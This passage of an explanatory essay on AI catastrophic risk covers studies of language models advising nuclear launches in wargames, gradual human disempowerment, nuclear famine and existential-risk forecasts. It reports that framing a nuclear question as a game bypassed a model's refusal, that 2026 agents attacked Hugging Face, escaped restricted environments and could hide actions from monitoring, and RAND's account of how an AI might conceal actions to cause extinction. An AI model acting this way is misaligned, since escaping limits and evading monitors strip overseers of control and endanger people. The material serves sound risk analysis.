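These rates look far lower than Payne's partly because the two studies count differently. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a model had many chances to use a nuclear weapon. If a model used one in 2% of its decisions, independently each time, it would use at least one in 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98^16), and at least one of two such players would in 48%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the incentives, since Jensen and colleagues' questions had no opponent to beat or territory to win.

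When models answered each question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others. A small tournament could easily miss this inconsistency. In a crisis, two officers could ask the same model the same question and receive very different advice. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, however, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

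The models' advice also varied by country. Across all the models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States. This may be bias, or it may reflect the models' information about each country's policies. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It increased the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike by four to eight percentage points for three models and made no significant difference for the other five.

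A model's advice on crises did not predict its advice on other nuclear questions. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers about crises, the highest share of any model, but it advised against cooperating in about 70% of its answers about arms control. The answer format may exaggerate the models' opposition to cooperating. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the arms control questions, the models chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

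### The same launch decision in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a question changes the answer. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest with another country, Beta, over a fictional resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy Beta and win the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality.

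Touchent varied how badly Alpha needed the launch. Alpha was losing in one version, even in another and far ahead in a third, where it would win without launching. Touchent ran each model through each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese.

When Alpha was far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese than in English when Alpha was ahead (13% compared with 53%). But it launched every time in French and Portuguese, so changing the language can also make a model more likely to launch. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

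The language in which a model reasoned seemed to matter more than the language of the question. In a further test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Touchent told the model which language to reason in:

| Language of the question | Language of the reasoning | Launches when Alpha was far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
| Japanese | English | 80% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

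The model wrote about the moral consequences of a launch much more often in Japanese than in English. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing reflects more memory of the atomic bombings, but this explanation is speculative, and the models almost never mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Another Claude model translated the prompts, and a slight change of tone could have affected the Claude results. A change of tone would not explain the result in the third row of the table, where the question was the same English text as in the first row.

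In the first row, an instruction unrelated to nuclear policy more than doubled the launch rate. The same question produced launches in 40% of runs before Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, and in 93% afterwards.

### One model, three different records

All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, so its results show how much the design of a test matters.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used or recommended nuclear weapons, as each study counts it |
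|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 plays |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country for up to 12–20 turns | 8 of 8 plays |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

GPT-5.2 launched most readily when the rules made a launch decisive and without penalty, so no single number in the last column measures how willing it is to use nuclear weapons. A strong chess program would also sacrifice every pawn to win, but that wouldn't show how it would treat soldiers. Touchent chose the game format because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

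That refusal suggests that the launch rates exaggerate the danger, since a model may refuse to answer a question it treats as real. But it also means that calling a decision a game was enough to bypass the refusal. Military planners regularly run wargames and exercises, so an officer might phrase a question this way without trying to trick the model. This sensitivity to wording is therefore a better reason for concern than any of the launch rates.

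Newer models have since replaced the three models that played in Payne's tournament and may behave differently. Testing them is easy because models can play thousands of games at little cost. More games would give more precise rates but would not show how a person would use a model's advice.

### How to test the effect of advice on people

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that political leaders would not follow an AI's advice against their own judgement, in which case even a very aggressive model might do little harm. But if automation bias affects leaders and their staff as it affects other people, a milder model could do more harm than an aggressive one whose advice they ignore. Researchers cannot settle this by observing models alone, because it depends on how people respond to the advice.

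A useful experiment would randomly assign participants to three groups and give each group the same crisis. One group would receive no advice, one would receive advice from a human analyst, and one would receive advice from a model. The researchers would then compare the groups' decisions, since a model's recommendation matters only if it changes a decision. Some of the advice should be deliberately wrong, to test whether participants notice. The participants should include officers and officials who do this work, under realistic time pressure, and the model should have the documents and instructions it would have in service. Jensen and colleagues warn that a system set up this way may behave differently from the basic models they tested.

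Some existing research covers parts of this. Lamparth and colleagues measured experts and models separately. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament to measure how people respond to an enemy's automated threat, not to advice from their own side's AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn came closer to testing advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), where they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulation, with help from either a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much. But most participants were members of the public, and the task was much simpler than a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues include experiments with people and models working together in their list of research still to be done.

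Finding enough participants would be difficult. Suppose 5% of officials would recommend a nuclear threat without advice, and 10% would if a model suggested it. An experiment would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and few countries have that many officials with experience of nuclear planning. Researchers would need fewer participants if they gave each person several simulated crises, or measured smaller steps towards escalation, such as putting forces on alert.

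## Whether people would notice and reverse a slow decline

A slow decline would give people years to respond. In the model of falling resilience described earlier, a society that began repairing the damage halfway through faced about a quarter of the risk of one that never did. Some people who fear gradual ruin think that nobody would notice in time, or that people would notice but could no longer do much about it. Their critics expect strikes, new laws and perhaps revolts long before that point.

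### The missing resistance

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and the account of gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedbacks that make the harm worse. He thinks both leave out stabilising feedbacks, in which people see what is happening, get angry and push back. He blames this omission on technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adjusts. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

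How people react to AI will depend on what they believe about it, even if they are wrong. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management might still win a law against replacing people with AI. Fear of a future technology could therefore change its course before it exists. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's expectations of AI become powerful enough to redirect its development or use. A forecast of disempowerment could even turn out wrong because it frightened people into acting.

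Workers have organised against new technology before. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI, and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use it.

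Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has strong worker protections and might soften job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party can directly control how companies use AI. This casts doubt on the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that the loss of influence would be global.

But resistance often fails. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and power looms spread despite the revolts. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting effect, and that suppressing one can strengthen the existing order for decades. He imagines a bloc of "AI loyalists", people whose jobs depend on AI and who would defend it. Early choices can also be hard to undo. Britain's railways still use the gauge that Parliament made standard in 1846, and an office that had rebuilt all its work around AI might find it just as hard to go back.

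His argument therefore gives good reason to expect sudden turns, but little reason to think most would be for the better. He is also slightly unfair to his opponents. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, though they think a government with AI surveillance and automated forces could stop one before it spread.

### Why noticing might not be enough

People might have little to complain about at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that hands much of its work to AI and gets less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Wages could also keep rising until shortly before automation is complete, as they do in a model from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Workers would then have the most reason to protest just as employers stopped needing them, so people who waited for clear proof of harm might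 act too late.

Countries that did act early could lose ground to those that did not. As MacInnes and colleagues (2024), quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, put it, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." Suppose half of the world economy restricts AI and grows 2% a year, while the other half does not and grows 5%. The cautious half's share of the world economy falls from 50% to about 36% after 20 years and 24% after 40, even if all of its governments keep their restrictions.

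In this example, the cautious countries still more than double their output in 40 years, and their citizens may accept the lost growth in order to keep control. But these countries would be in trouble if the faster-growing ones used their wealth to threaten them or buy up their companies. Restrictions also get harder to enforce as they become more expensive, because companies gain more by evading them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps.

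Kasirzadeh could reply that the propaganda and surveillance in her scenario would make it harder for people to organise. She compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. Real frogs usually jump out when the water gets uncomfortable, but the members of a society would have to agree to act.

### The case for slow change

Gradual disempowerment could take decades, but slower change would give people more time to correct mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast the models improve. Companies first have to turn new methods into useful products, and then people have to change how they work.

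Electricity had no clear effect on productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. More people use it now, and for more of their work, but the gap between trying a tool and relying on it still matters.

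Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Epic, an American health records company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in internal tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators more cautious about the next tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition always defeats caution. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulators made them bear the cost. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was the careful one and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving business. But a car crash is easy to trace, because it has a victim, a time and an obvious manufacturer. They contrast this with social media, where researchers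 still disagree about how much harm the recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. A gradual loss of influence would be at least as hard to trace. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, where countries have the strongest reasons to race.

Much like their opponents, they think that requiring a person to approve every decision usually leads that person to approve without really checking, or leaves the system unable to compete with a cheaper and less safe one. They would rely instead on audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and they expect supervising AI to become a large part of many people's jobs. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that a change can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one. Electric motors took decades to spread, but they could never have replaced the managers and voters who decided how to use them.

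Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience before harm occurs, for example by protecting the free press, setting up early warning systems and making companies report incidents. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summed up the world's preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track", though his 2026 essay with Kapoor, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which people on both sides of the debate support. They blame a political system in which too many people can block a decision. Their hopes that society will adapt therefore depend partly on a government they consider bad at ordinary policymaking.

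### The pauses and pledges of 2026

The events of 2026 support both sides. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI slowed down, though no law required it to. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that OpenAI kept its largest planned training runs on hold for longer, while smaller runs and work on products continued. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring would last longer, and OpenAI estimated that it would need about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, according to the Russian magazine *Profil*.

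In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports.

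These decisions are good evidence that people react to visible incidents, but weaker evidence that they would reverse a slow decline, because the pauses were short and were meant to make further development safer. OpenAI also relied on teams of AI agents to check its repairs by trying to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed those flaws before it resumed training. This was a sensible test that people might have done less well, but it also resembles the process Christiano described, in which people leave the checking of AI to AI.

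Outside reviewers provided a limited human check. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it found in a review that began after the conspicuous Hugging Face attack led it to look for other incidents.

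Anthropic had already shown how competition can weaken a promise to stop. In February it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This reasoning is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues expect from companies, even though Anthropic describes safety as its main purpose.

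In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to accepting evaluators, which it could do without falling behind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to accept them too. Both companies may sincerely want to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. If so, a rule that applied to every company could achieve much more than separate promises.

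On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He later agreed with China's leader that humans should be involved in major military operations, so he did not oppose every limit on AI. But neither the accord nor that agreement deals with people's influence over the economy or the state.

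The year's pauses all followed events that people could date and describe. No company stopped training because its customers had come to depend on its models, or because officials had forgotten how to do their jobs. The Hollywood strike shows that people can resist a slower change, but the writers had a union, a contract to negotiate and a clear idea of what they might lose. A public that gradually stops questioning the advice it receives has none of these.

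### Why the ozone layer was easier to save than the climate

People have noticed and reversed a slow, invisible harm before. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station had thinned by about a third in spring. An American satellite had recorded the loss too, but the software that processed its data had flagged the low readings as probable errors.

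Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs, before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic hole. They later strengthened the agreement into a complete phase-out. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which put those countries at a disadvantage. Richer countries paid poorer ones to switch away from CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had long opposed regulation but came to support limits in 1986, when it expected it could sell substitutes. Scientists now expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2066.

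Governments learned about climate change at around the same time and signed a treaty on it in 1992, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60%. The problem was already much harder to correct because fossil fuels powered most of the world economy and the alternatives cost more for decades. Jedlička uses fossil fuels as an example of a technology whose dangers people may recognise only after it is deeply entrenched.

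| | Ozone loss | Climate change | Loss of influence to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people measure it? | Yes, directly | Yes, directly | Only through indirect signs |
| Who has to change? | A few chemical companies and their customers | Almost everyone who uses energy | Most companies and governments |
| What does acting alone cost? | Little, once substitutes existed | A lot, until clean energy became cheap | Perhaps a lot, if rivals do not follow |
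| Does the harm weaken those who must correct it? | Hardly at all | Somewhat, through disasters and poverty | Yes, if the argument for disempowerment is right |

Gradual disempowerment looks more like climate change in most of these respects, and worse in the last. Governments might have to regulate AI through officials and courts that already rely on it for their judgement, a problem they don't face when regulating emissions. Still, cheaper renewable energy and new policies have made the highest emissions scenarios implausible, though too late to prevent serious damage to coral reefs. People might similarly recover some of their influence over AI after losing more than they intended.

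Countries could also follow the Montreal Protocol's example and restrict trade with those that refused to keep people in charge of important decisions. This would reduce the competitive advantage of refusing. Inspectors would find it much harder to check whether people were in charge than to check a shipment of CFCs, because a company can easily claim that a person made a decision.

### How to tell whether human influence is falling

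Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence separately in the economy, culture and politics. Most of the signs in the table come from their proposals. Each sign has a possible harmless explanation, so a change in several at once would be much stronger evidence of declining human influence than a change in one.

| What to measure | Sign of falling influence | Possible innocent explanation |
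|---|---|---|
| Income | Workers receive a smaller share of output, and more goes to AI | Ordinary people own the AI companies |
| Company decisions | AI makes more of the major decisions and spends more money unsupervised | Owners can still easily change its instructions |
| Lawmaking | AI drafts more laws, and they become harder for people to understand | The subjects have become more complicated |
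| Elections | A change of government has less effect on policy than it used to | The main parties agree |
| Police and armed forces | AI takes over tasks in which a person could refuse an order | The tasks were dangerous and commanders remain accountable |
| Culture | AI creates more of what people read and watch, and more people form close relationships with it | People have good alternatives and prefer this |

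Even a sign that is easy to measure may take years to become clear. Suppose that workers' share of income falls by 0.3 percentage points a year, while booms and recessions move it up or down at random by about one point. Statisticians would need about ten years of data to have a good chance of distinguishing the decline from random variation, and by then the share would have fallen by three points. In a real economy, detecting the decline could take longer, because a recession often affects several years in a row.

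A reassuring measure can also hide a decline. In the 1980s, trawlers off Newfoundland kept catching plenty of cod because they had become better at finding the remaining shoals. Canadian scientists relied partly on those catches to estimate the population, and their estimates were too high. The cod population collapsed, and the government closed the fishery in 1992. People could misjudge AI in a similar way if they relied on rising output and satisfied customers, since both can continue while people lose influence.

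Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, or where the point of no return might be. One way to get better evidence is to test whether people can still take back control. Each year, a ministry could have its officials decide a random sample of benefit claims without AI, and record how long they took and how many mistakes they made. It could also order a small change in the rules and check whether the decisions changed as intended. If the officials did worse every year, the ministry would find out that it was losing the ability to work without AI before everyone who could teach the others had left.

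## How likely each catastrophe is and whether it would be permanent

A nuclear war could kill most people and still leave enough survivors to rebuild, while a gradual loss of human influence might last forever without killing anyone. A forecast is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which kind of loss it covers.

### Famine after a nuclear war

A nuclear war might kill far more people through hunger than through the explosions. Burning cities would produce soot, and the heat of the fires could carry some of it into the stratosphere, where no rain falls to wash it out. The soot would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Climate, crop and fishery models from 2022 give these estimates for three possible wars:

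| War | Weapons used | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller war | 100 | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger war | 500 | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| The United States and its allies against Russia | 4,400 | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

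In the largest war, calories from the main crops fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Australia and New Zealand suffer least.

The hunger figures assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain they now feed to animals. If countries instead shared all their food, wasted none of it and gave all the grain to people, there would be enough for everyone even after the larger war between India and Pakistan. The number of deaths would therefore depend on how governments responded as well as on how much soot the war produced.

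Scientists disagree about such estimates, including how much soot would reach the stratosphere, as Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a war with 100 small bombs and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. Critics replied that the team had modelled a suburb with too little to burn and had stopped the simulated fire too early. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, later found that the outcome depends heavily on how much fuel is in the burning area.

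The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review of the evidence ordered by Congress, does not settle the matter. Its committee ran no models of its own. It found that researchers know little about how much flammable material cities contain, how rubble burns or how quickly rain would remove the soot. Errors in estimating the fires would carry over into the estimates of cooling and harvests. The committee also criticises earlier studies for assuming that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when it would more likely fire about half. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the table's largest war.

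This dispute matters a great deal for the number of deaths but less for whether the catastrophe would be permanent. Even after the largest war, about a billion people would survive the bombs and the famine, roughly as many as were alive in 1800. The climate would mostly recover within about a decade, although the National Academies committee warns that some cooling could last for decades and that spreading ice might make it last much longer. Neither set of estimates includes radioactive fallout.

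### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025, researchers at RAND published a study of whether an AI that set out to kill everyone could succeed. They did not estimate how likely an AI was to try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They tried to disprove it by working out how AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or the climate.

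They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland. Even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was a more plausible route. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

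People could survive ordinary climate change by moving, if necessary to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI attempting this would have to get the gases made without inspectors noticing.

For any of these routes, Vermeer writes, an AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction
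- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people, because it would have to hunt down survivors after society collapsed

Vermeer thinks that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

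The first requirement is open to doubt. Bostrom's paperclip maker would not aim to kill anyone, but each year it could take over more of the land people live on, so it would not have to reach every isolated community in one attack. Yudkowsky and Soares would also object that a superintelligence might invent methods the RAND team did not consider.

RAND's study counts only complete extinction. It excludes other existential catastrophes, such as an AI leaving a million people alive but never letting them rebuild.

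### Recovery from collapse

People have rebuilt after many collapses. The palace states of Greece fell around 1200 BC, and the Greeks stopped writing. They began writing again about 400 years later, in an alphabet they adapted from the Phoenicians. Europe's population took well over a century to recover from the Black Death, but most governments, churches and universities survived.

After 1492, disease and conquest killed perhaps 90% of the people in many regions of the Americas, and the Aztec and Inca states never returned. Millions of their people survived, but the Spanish had taken control of the land and the government. Even when many people survive a catastrophe, their society may not recover if someone else holds power over them.

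A global collapse may also be harder to reverse than a local one. The Greeks could borrow an alphabet because the Phoenicians still had one, but after a worldwide collapse there might be no unaffected neighbour. Most people in rich countries cannot grow their own food, and a modern farm depends on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts from far away. Survivors who tried to rebuild industry would also find much of the most accessible coal and oil already used up.

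But survivors would inherit books, tools, scrap metal and crops that farmers had improved over thousands of years. The National Academies committee notes that global connections could help people recover as well as spread the harm. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so people would probably reinvent it if they had to. The evidence that they would reinvent industry is weaker, because the Industrial Revolution began in one country and other countries copied it.

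Even a very small population could grow back, given enough time. If 5,000 people survived and their number increased by 1% a year, the years needed to reach 8 billion would be:

ln(8,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1,430

At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the growth rate before modern medicine, recovery would take about 14,300 years. If the natural extinction risk is 1 in 14,000 a year, the cautious upper bound inferred from how long humanity has survived, the population would have about a 10% chance of dying out during the faster recovery and a 64% chance during the slower one. The risk might be higher for a few thousand people in one place, because a single drought or epidemic could kill them all.

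A collapse that left many millions of people alive would therefore probably not be permanent, unless its causes persisted or something prevented the survivors from rebuilding. Kasirzadeh could defend the accumulative hypothesis as an account of existential risk by arguing that a damaged climate would keep harming the survivors, or that whoever controlled the remaining AI systems would keep the survivors powerless.

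### Permanent loss without mass death

Gradual disempowerment could be permanent even if nobody died. To regain influence they had lost to AI, people might have to overcome working institutions that had automated police and didn't need human labour. Survivors of a nuclear war would face hunger and ruins, but no one would necessarily oppose their efforts to rebuild.

Past tyrannies ended when a ruler died without a capable heir, soldiers changed sides or a foreign army invaded. AI systems do not age, and automated forces might not change sides. If people had lost influence everywhere, no free country would remain to send an army.

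Whether a loss of influence is permanent depends on whether the chance of recovery persists. If people had a 1% chance each year of regaining their influence, they would have a 63% chance of doing so within a century and over 99% within 500 years, so the loss would be long but almost certainly temporary. If the chance started at 1% but shrank by a tenth every year, because the institutions were getting better at preventing recovery, people would have only about a 10% chance of ever succeeding.

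Nobody knows which case is more realistic. Institutions run by AI might compete with one another, break down or change in ways that gave people another chance to regain control. No political system has lasted even 10,000 years, but none has had AI to defend it. It is therefore much harder to test whether disempowerment would be permanent than whether it could happen.

### Ord's estimates and the 2022 tournament

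The best-known estimates of existential risk are Ord's, published in 2020. He put the total risk over the next century at 1 in 6 and warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises a forecasting exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. Specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the likelihood of a catastrophe and of human extinction by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

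The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. The table shows the superforecasters' figures for each danger next to Ord's.

| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.1% | 0.38% |
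| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered disease | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | No separate question | No separate question |
| Natural hazards | 0.01% | 1% for disease, 0.05% for the rest | Under 0.01% |
| All dangers | 17% | 9% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates suggests that they expected about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes and 1 in 6 AI catastrophes to end in extinction. These ratios are rough because each estimate is the median of a separate set of answers.

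The figures also give limited support to people who worry more about nature. The superforecasters thought natural disease was slightly more likely than engineered disease, and about half as likely as AI, to kill a tenth of humanity. They thought asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards were much less dangerous, and that all the natural hazards together added very little to the risk of extinction.

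*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that superforecasters and specialists disagreed most about AI. Specialists in AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, about six times the superforecasters' figure, and the chance of extinction at 3%, about eight times theirs. The two groups had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither changed the other's estimates much.

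The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives unusual attention to existential risk. Half of the experts also dropped out. These facts could explain some of the gap, but they don't show which group is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later reported that the experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on 38 of the short-term questions. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, years earlier than either group had expected. Underestimating progress is a reason to revise forecasts about when AI will become powerful, but it does not show that powerful AI would cause a catastrophe.

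### Forecasts of nuclear war

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of experts on nuclear risk, covered a smaller disaster, in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate of its probability was 5% among 110 experts, 1% among 41 superforecasters and 10% among a sample of the American public.

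Earlier surveys used other outcomes and dates. Converting the figures to yearly rates removes only the difference in dates:

| Year and participants | Outcome | Median forecast | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005, 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022, 12 nuclear experts | The death of at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
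| 2024, 110 nuclear experts | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | About 0.26% |

No nuclear attack occurred in the ten years after 2005. That does not prove the forecast wrong, because the experts had estimated an 80% chance of a decade without one.

The 2024 participants also estimated how particular events would change the risk. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it, and gave the invasion a 25% chance of happening by 2030. The experts thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but was much less likely. Supposing that submarines became easier to detect did not change the median forecast. That is some evidence against the fear that better tracking would push leaders to launch early, although the experts may have expected other weapons to survive.

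The experts thought that six policies together would halve the risk. The two most popular were a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis and the fail-safe reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants. These comparisons could be useful even if the 5% estimate is wrong, since halving the risk is valuable whether it starts at 1% or 10%.

### Newer surveys of AI researchers

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some participants estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control of AI is one way that advances in AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability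 cannot be higher than the first. The difference was probably due to the wording of the questions.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find the reasons behind such figures. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Of the experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals lead to the same subgoals. The least concerned experts tended to know least about such ideas. They might worry more if they studied the arguments, but people who already worry are also more likely to study them.

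Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes this view of people who offer a p(doom): "They're just giving you their gut feeling." That fairly describes many individual figures. Forecasters in the tournament had to explain their reasoning, but doing so did not bring their estimates much closer together.

### Why the numbers cannot simply be ranked

Ord's 10% for AI looks twice as large as the nuclear experts' 5%, but it covers a century and theirs covers about 20 years. If the risk from AI were the same every year, the yearly rate *r* would satisfy (1 − *r*)^100 = 0.9, which gives:

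*r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/100) ≈ 0.00105, or about 1 in 950 a year

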